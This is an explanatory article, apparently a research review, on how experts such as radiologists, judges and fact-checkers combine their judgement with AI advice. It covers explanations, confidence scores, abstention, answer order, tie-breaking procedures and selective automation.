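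The same habit of averaging one's own forecast with an algorithm's leads people to rely on the algorithm too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and is usually right, while the manager's own forecast is 80. In an ordinary week the manager should accept 100, but averaging gives 90. The next week the manager learns of an outdoor festival that will add 50 sales, which the algorithm's forecast of 100 doesn't account for. The best forecast is now 150. The manager's own forecast rises to 130, and averaging it with the algorithm's gives 115.

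| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Average | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Festival week | 100 | 130 | 115 | 150 |

The manager follows the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second. A better method is to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacks. Experts do have such information. Radiologists, for example, became more accurate when they saw clinical histories that their AI lacked. But the method works only if the expert knows what information the algorithm has already used. A manager who adds 50 sales for a festival that is already in the forecast counts those sales twice and orders too many umbrellas.

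### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame can also affect whether an expert overrules an algorithm. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed the problem too.

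Jurors can reasonably treat an ignored AI warning as evidence of carelessness, but that evidence is weaker if the AI often gives false warnings. When bleeds are rare, most warnings may be false, so a radiologist who rejects one would usually be right, but only the mistakes end up in court. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when told the AI's error rate.

Liability can make it safer for doctors to follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose a radiologist believes that a scan flagged by an AI has a 1 in 200 chance of showing a real disease. Missing the disease would do $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $500, and a $600 follow-up isn't worthwhile. If missing a flagged disease would also cost the radiologist $50,000, the expected loss rises to $750, and the radiologist has a reason to order the follow-up. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about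 this kind of defensive medicine. Doctors in several trials rejected a lot of sound advice, so liability could also do some good, but it encourages them to accept unsound warnings as well.

Judges can be blamed when someone they release commits a crime. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for a mistake, because they can share it with the algorithm. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, designed to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack.

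Public scrutiny can also make judges more likely to follow harsh advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so the judges were probably more worried about criticism, not better at recognising when the algorithm was right.

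## What should the advice tell the expert?

An expert can't easily tell whether to overrule an algorithm without knowing what it took into account, and a bare answer gives no hint of that. Advice can contain more than an answer, or less. For a patient who is short of breath, an AI could display any of these:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Pulmonary embolism |
| Probability | Pulmonary embolism: 40% |
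| Reasons | Pulmonary embolism, because one calf is swollen and the patient took a long flight last week |
| Alternatives | Pulmonary embolism, heart failure or pneumonia |
| Alert | Check this patient's legs |
| No answer | No advice on this patient |

Ideally, the content of the advice makes experts more likely to follow it when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Experts' overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does both. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with an expert, anything that persuades the expert to follow it more often will raise the expert's accuracy, even if the expert gets no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

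### Reasons and the cost of checking them

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding reasons to AI advice does more than persuade. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw reasons. The reasons were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the law-school questions.

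Giving people reasons for the AI's answer did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced its answer. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, the reasons tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

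The law-school arguments made wrong answers hard to spot. No automated method could produce reasonable arguments, so one of the researchers prepared them, including a logical case for each wrong answer. Participants could therefore learn little about whether an answer was right from how convincing its argument was.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that giving people the reasons for advice can help them reject it when it is wrong. In five experiments, 731 lay people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

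The drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, but in the largest ones it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by the cost of checking. People check the AI's answer if the likely benefit is worth the effort. For example, if a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 10 minutes, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check that catches every error is worth 2 minutes. With some invented times, the results look like this:

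| Maze and explanation | Time to check without it | Time to check with it | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn route | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Check either way |
| Large maze, drawn route | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Check only with the explanation |
| Large maze, written directions | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Don't check either way |

An explanation changes what people do only if it makes checking the advice easy enough to be worthwhile. This can also explain Bansal's results. People needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little time. A law-school question took about a minute, but checking an argument for one of the answers required much of the same reasoning as answering the question.

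An explanation must be quick to read and must also look different when the advice is wrong. A route through a wall is visibly wrong, but a well-written argument for a wrong answer may not be. In one version of the maze experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect such an error could reject the answer without asking a person. Explanations are more useful when an expert can quickly check something that the software can't.

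Explanations can also change people's attitudes to the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly made people less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes abandoned right answers more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so it is less certain that the attitudes caused the errors.

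### A diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Language models can present the same advice in many formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

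| Format | Gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. For the list, these columns show how often radiologists chose its first diagnosis.

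The gain from step-by-step reasoning was plausibly between 5.3 and 19.2 points. The gains from the other two formats could easily be due to chance. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the list was the longest format, averaging about 209 words compared with 189 for the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis.

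Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. If radiologists follow right advice 90% of the time, one more right diagnosis in 20 can raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The gap between these two groups was 7.2 points. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Each group also had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so one group may have been more skilled by chance.

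The evidence against the list is stronger. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and lower down in three others, but radiologists usually chose the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named diagnoses assume the list is complete and stop thinking of others. A list did seem to help doctors who had not thought of a rare blood disease, but it may be less useful to a doctor who already has several plausible diagnoses in mind and needs to choose between them.

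GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. A more accurate model would get the first diagnosis on its list wrong less often, and Spitzer and colleagues think the list format might then be appropriate.

### Pointing without prescribing

Advice can also tell an expert where to look without suggesting a conclusion. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), call this an attention signal, and call a specific recommendation an action signal. They compared the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in some games, the AI showed players the best move. In other games it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

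Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on later moves. Players did better overall with either kind of help than with none.

Poulidis and colleagues think that players who were shown the best move put in less effort and were then unprepared for the position it led to. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a participant who said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

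The best move may also have led to positions that were harder to play. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a move may be optimal only if it is followed by other optimal moves, which a person may fail to find. In an invented example, one move gives a player an 80% chance of winning if they play perfectly afterwards, but only 50% if they play as they usually do. A simpler move gives them a 65% chance with their usual play, so an adviser should recommend it. A doctor could face the same problem if an AI recommends a treatment that works best with frequent dose adjustments, but the clinic can see the patient only once a month.

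Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while less experienced players got less of that benefit. An alert helps only someone who can work out what to do about it. The same is probably true in medicine, where an experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour as soon as an AI points to it, while a trainee may look at the right spot and see nothing wrong.

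The AI in the chess experiment was extremely accurate, whereas many medical alerts are false. A false alert wastes time but doesn't give the doctor a wrong diagnosis to copy. But doctors who see too many false alerts may start dismissing alerts without looking. They may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the NHS mammogram readers seemed to do when the AI had missed a cancer.

### Confidence scores

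A confidence score can help people decide when to rely on the AI. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident (96%) and on 18 of the other 25 (72%). A sensible person would accept nearly all its confident answers and rely more on their own judgement for the rest. If people were right on 82% of the less certain reviews, as they were on the reviews overall, they would be right 89% of the time. People who saw the scores did reach 89%. But they may have done so in another way, and every group with the AI saw the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped.

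This works only if the scores are calibrated. The AI's original scores were not, so Bansal's team corrected them before showing them to anyone. Suppose the AI had shown a score of 95% for the 25 answers of which only 72% were right. Someone who was right on 82% of those reviews alone, but deferred to the AI because of its high score, would lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. Scores that are too low can also reduce accuracy. If the AI had shown a score of only 75% for the set of answers of which 96% were right, the same person would have relied on their own judgement and lost 14 points.

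A miscalibrated score does no harm if it doesn't change the decision. For example, someone who would accept the AI's answer at 96% would also accept it at 99%. But a miscalibrated score can mislead an expert who combines it with other evidence. If the AI reports 95% when the accurate figure is 72%, the expert would use odds of 19 to 1 instead of about 2.6 to 1, and the AI's evidence would seem about seven times as strong as it is.

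Calibrated scores don't remove the errors an AI makes with high confidence. An AI that is right on 96% of its confident answers is wrong on one in 25, and people have little reason to look closely at that one. Bansal and colleagues gave people the argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure about, but they did not become more accurate overall. The researchers suggest people may have struggled to find the errors the AI made confidently.

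Even a calibrated probability can mislead experts who don't know how it relates to their own evidence. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's uncertain predictions seemed to mislead radiologists in this way.

An AI can also express doubt in words. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people use AI to look up information.

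### Declining to advise

An AI that is unsure can also give no advice, which researchers call abstention. In the beer-review experiment, withholding the less confident half of the AI's answers would have removed seven of its eight errors, along with 18 right answers. The AI was right on 72% of those reviews, so withholding its answers would help people who do better than that alone. Abstention would also help the radiologists who did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction.

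Abstention may also affect how people respond to the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 lay people who made eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The researchers told some participants that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and for this group it withheld advice on two of the decisions. The researchers then compared how often people accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

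| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts were more willing to accept the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained. Other people became less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, and that abstention gives them a rest. Self-rated experts who experienced abstention reported less mental effort.

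The version of the AI that always advised recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen an equally good option. The other version stayed silent in those cases, which may explain part of the difference. Confident people may have become less receptive because the AI suggested alternatives to good choices, not because it advised too often.

The experiment also provides better evidence about persuasion than about accuracy. The AI's advice was always sound, but accepting it sometimes meant switching from one option to an equally good one. The AI also abstained at random, so people could not infer from an abstention how difficult the decision was. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention did make self-rated experts more accurate, but greater willingness to accept advice would be harmful if the advice were often wrong.

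An AI that abstains needs to tell the expert that it has done so. A radiologist who sees no marks on a scan may conclude that the AI found nothing, when it was too unsure to give an answer. A message that the AI could not assess the scan would prevent that mistake.

### Why an unexplained answer can persuade more

Bansal's participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer when it came with reasons, but reasons could make experts less likely to accept it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an AI can persuade more people by giving no reasons.

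In the model, an expert and an AI can disagree for two reasons. In an attention difference, the AI has detected something the expert overlooked. In a comprehension difference, both have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Suppose a radiologist has cleared a scan that the AI flags as suspicious. She will probably change her mind if the AI points to a tumour she missed. But if it points to a shadow she has already dismissed as a scar, she will change her mind only if she trusts its judgement more than her own.

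If the AI gives no reasons, she has to consider both possibilities:

chance of disease = P(overlooked) × chance if she overlooked something + P(interpretation) × chance if they only interpret the evidence differently

Suppose the two causes are equally likely. If she overlooked something, the chance of disease is 90%, and if they disagree only about the scar, it is 30%. When the AI gives no reasons, her estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. If she acts on whichever conclusion is more likely, she follows the AI every time. In what Li and colleagues call the averaging effect, the possibility of an oversight makes the AI's weaker claims more persuasive. When the AI gives its reasons, she follows it only if she has overlooked something.

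The effect is stronger for people who often overlook things. A very attentive radiologist might put the chance of an oversight at only 20%. Her estimate would then be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, and she would keep her own diagnosis.

Persuading more people doesn't make them more accurate. In the example with equally likely causes, the radiologist is right 60% of the time without reasons. With reasons, she is right in 90% of the cases where she overlooked something and 70% of the others, or 80% overall. Reasons can help even when she and the AI agree. If both clear a scan but the AI also shows her something she missed, she may realise that the scan is suspicious.

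Li and colleagues argue that hiding an AI's reasons can still improve accuracy when experts worry about their reputation. In their model, a highly skilled doctor correctly sticks to her own interpretation of evidence that both she and the AI have seen. A less skilled doctor would do better to follow the AI, but he rejects its advice too, because following it would reveal his weakness to an employer who can see why he and the AI disagreed. If the AI gives no reasons, even the skilled doctor may follow it in case she has overlooked something, so the less skilled doctor can follow it without revealing his weakness. Average accuracy improves if enough of the doctors are less skilled.

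The main model behind this argument assumes that doctors care only about their reputation. The benefit may disappear if the employer later checks who was right, and letting doctors consult the AI privately could also protect their reputation without hiding the reasons from them. The model also assumes that the AI sometimes misses features but doesn't detect ones that aren't there. A few false findings don't change the conclusion, but if false findings are the main kind of error, hiding the reasons makes the AI less persuasive.

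Some evidence from real workplaces fits the model. Li and colleagues cite Clement and colleagues (2024), who found that recommendations for anti-rejection drugs were followed more often when they came without explanations. They also cite DeStefano and colleagues (2022), who found that people were more likely to follow an inventory algorithm they couldn't interpret than a similarly accurate one they could.

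Bansal's experiment may have found a different effect because its participants were lay people with no professional reputation to protect, and because the reasons they saw were arguments for the AI's answer. A specialist who has already considered and rejected such an argument has less reason to be impressed by it.

Reasons could also reduce signal dependence neglect, the double-counting that Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiment with radiologists. If the AI shows that its estimate depends on a scar, the radiologist knows not to count the scar twice. Alex Moehring, one of the experiment's researchers, suggests going further. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, he proposes training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using.

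### One scan, three messages

A radiologist examines a chest X-ray, notices a faint shadow at the top of the right lung, decides it is an old scar and clears the scan. The AI disagrees. Suppose that in 100 cases like this, it has found a nodule she overlooked in 40 and is reacting to a harmless scar in the other 60. The nodules need a follow-up CT scan and the scars don't. When there is a nodule, the AI could display one of these messages:

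- Bare answer: "Suspicious. CT scan recommended."
- Reasons: "Suspicious. CT scan recommended because of a 9 mm nodule behind the left collarbone, which was not on last year's X-ray."
- Alert: "Look again behind the left collarbone."

When the AI is reacting to a scar, the second and third messages would point to the scar instead. No single experiment described here compared these messages, so the predictions combine results from mazes, chess and radiology.

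If the AI gives only its answer, the radiologist can't tell whether she has overlooked something. If she considers a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, she should order a CT scan whenever the risk is above one in three. The risk here is 40%, so she should scan all 100 patients, even though 60 of them won't need it. In practice she might give the AI too little weight and order no scans, which would miss all 40 nodules.

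With the reasons, she can look behind the collarbone and compare the two X-rays in a few seconds. The maze experiments suggest that such an easy check will help her reject wrong advice. If she recognises 36 of the 40 nodules and correctly dismisses 54 of the 60 scars, she misses four nodules and orders six needless scans. If missing a nodule is twice as harmful as a needless scan, the total harm is 14, compared with 60 if she scans everyone and 80 if she scans nobody. A reason she can't check, such as "the texture suggests cancer", would probably just make her more likely to order a scan, whether or not the AI was right.

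The alert should give an experienced radiologist most of the same benefit, because she can recognise a nodule once she looks in the right place. It may also keep her thinking about the rest of the image, as it did for the chess players. A trainee might look straight at the nodule and mistake it for a blood vessel, so he would probably need the reasons too. But inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in the mammogram and brain-scan experiments, so a confident message about a scar would probably lead trainees to order more needless scans.

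## When should experts see AI advice, and which cases should they decide?

The effect of AI advice can depend on when the expert sees it. A radiologist who sees the AI's finding before she opens the scan may search the rest of the scan less carefully, while one who sees it after writing her report may not want to change the report. An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone, or collect the expert's and the AI's answers separately, without giving either one the other's answer.

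### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons at once. Others had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

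When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once made the same mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs (d = 0.36). The three forcing designs worked about equally well, but people without any AI did even better on meals where the AI was wrong.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
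| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have lost about as many correct answers on meals where the AI was right as they gained on meals where it was wrong. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

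Forcing also takes time. The study took about 15 minutes for 26 questions, so a 30-second wait was nearly as long as the average time per question. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but these two differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose a design based on which one its doctors prefer.

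### Professionals who answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output alongside each image, while the other recorded provisional answers before seeing it.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first took no extra time, but these radiologists found the AI less useful. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its advice first did only marginally better than those who answered first, because they also followed more of its mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening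 findings, perhaps because radiologists check those carefully anyway.

In the trial of a customised GPT-4 by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (plausible range 1 to 16). This fits the calculation from the meals experiment, since GPT-4 alone did better than either group and doctors had more to gain by following it.

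The trial also showed that a language model asked for a second opinion may repeat the doctor's diagnoses. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor went first, the doctor's answers were already in the conversation. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI write its analysis before anyone enters the doctor's opinion, then hiding the analysis until the doctor has answered.

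A smaller comparison, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), found that specialists who used an AI while working out a diagnosis did about as well as those who saw its output afterwards. The first group had only three specialists, so the study could have missed a large difference. In emergencies, avoiding a delay in seeing the AI's advice may matter more than forming an independent judgment first. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding AI predictions until users have made a preliminary choice, but three of its participants wanted warnings of high sepsis risk to appear immediately.

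### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

People who answer first still have to decide whether to change their minds, which they do reluctantly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure that never asks them to. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and for a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
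2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

Suppose people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first person and the AI are both right in 60, both wrong in 5 and disagree in 35. A second person who decides those 35 gets about 26 right, for a total of 86, which is better than either a person or the AI alone. But if people are right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the total is about 70, well below the AI alone, because the second person settles disagreements little better than a coin toss would.

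Berger and his colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included spotting skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They took answers that people had given without AI, paired up everyone who had judged the same case, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received AI advice.

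The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. The reason lies in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | Second person as tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer matched the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI's | 80% | 47% |

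People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend. The procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice when the AI was right, and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure was more accurate overall. If those differences stayed the same, it would remain more accurate until the AI was wrong in nearly half of all cases.

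The procedure has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with AI advice worked alone. Adding a second person with AI advice might have improved their results too. Nobody has yet shown how real tie-breakers behave when they know that a colleague and an AI disagree about every case they are given.

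The procedure also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people without AI advice were right only 51% of the time.

If senior experts are scarce, Berger and colleagues suggest using them as tie-breakers. In their data, when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of people, the least accurate third gained 17 points more from the procedure than from AI advice. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with AI advice.

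### Mixed groups

The same idea applies to larger groups and to questions with many possible answers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined over 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five language models gave for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of models did better than 85% of the individual professionals. Groups with both people and models did best, and adding a single model to a group of people, or a person to a group of models, improved the results.

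Mixed groups did well because people and models made different mistakes. When the models failed, a person often knew the answer. The study used models of the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, and better models leave fewer mistakes to correct, so it is unclear how much people would add to current models. The groups were also simulated, and the cases were written summaries, not real patients.

Combining answers isn't always safe, even when everyone involved is well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, unless it practically always follows the same one. This invented set of 24 patients shows how that can happen:

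| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. For example, the doctor gives five patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and three of them have it. Each would also classify 19 of the 24 patients correctly by answering "yes" when the estimate is above 50%. But averaging their estimates gives 45% for all six patients with the disease, so the average misses all six and classifies only 18 patients correctly. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result.

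The theorem's one exception is to let one party overrule the other only when the party overruling is completely certain. Otherwise, combining their judgments safely requires either independent errors or data on how the doctor and the AI perform on the same cases. In the example, such data would show that the patient has the disease when the doctor's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 30%.

### Letting the AI decide where it does better

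Selective automation means letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) presents a way to choose which cases to automate, using data on how people respond to the AI.

Suppose a calibrated AI assigns probability x to a statement being true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. The AI should decide alone wherever V(x) is below the AI's own probability of being right.

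Take 1,000 statements that the AI considers 81% likely to be true. By calling them all true, the AI gets 810 right. People who see "81%" get about 790 right, so asking them costs 20 correct answers. For 1,000 statements at 50%, the AI gets 500 right and people get about 620, so people should decide. The researchers' estimates give these results:

| AI's probability (x) | AI alone is right | People who see x are right | Who should decide |
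|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People should decide when the AI's probability, x, is between 33% and 69%. If they used x perfectly, V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI's answer.

The estimates come from 1,501 American adults who checked statements drawn from Wikipedia in July 2024. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers used V(x) to predict how accurate different policies would be, then tested five policies on new participants. In the table, time per statement counts statements the AI decided alone as taking zero time.

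| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
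| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. People who decided every statement with GPT-4o's help did no better than GPT-4o alone, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than using the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. In their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had likewise found that most cases should go to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone.

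### Too sure of themselves

When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they didn't adjust their answers enough towards its answers. Either they underrated the AI (automation neglect) or they overrated what they had found out themselves (overconfidence). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that correcting automation neglect would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for correcting overconfidence. Participants' answers show the overconfidence directly, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

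The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, hospitals need different remedies from websites that use lay fact-checkers. Telling overconfident fact-checkers that the AI is accurate would help little, because they already believe it. The estimate depends on assumptions about what people knew before they saw the AI's probability, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

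### What happens when the AI improves

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a better AI without running another experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, web access and used its probabilities in place of GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
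| Best division of the statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement made the results slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but it would make them 3.4 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Under the best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven. That would add less than half a percentage point to overall accuracy, because people would be only slightly more accurate than the AI on most of those statements.

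Even this may overstate what people can add. The researchers checked 20 of the statements that Sol was marked wrong on, and in 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that held for all the errors, Sol's real error rate would be about 5%, not 14%. However, the calculation assumes that people in 2026 would respond to a given probability as people did in 2024. Someone who knows how good the newer model is might follow it more readily.

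### When the method does not apply

The participants were lay people checking facts that anyone could look up. An expert may have information that no AI receives, such as a patient's medical history or what a defendant says in court, which would raise V(x). An organisation therefore has to estimate V(x) for its own staff.

To do that, it needs cases with known answers. A hospital can often check a suspected fracture against a later scan, but a court can't calculate V(x) for bail in the same way because it never learns what detained defendants would have done if released. The basic version also counts all errors equally, although the researchers note that the method can use other measures, such as one that treats a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

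In some cases a person must decide, however accurate the AI is. Berger and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, and that people, unlike algorithms, can be held responsible. A judge choosing a sentence also has to consider blame, which measures of accuracy leave out. If automation is ruled out, the fact-checking results support showing people the AI's probability. A simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked just as well.

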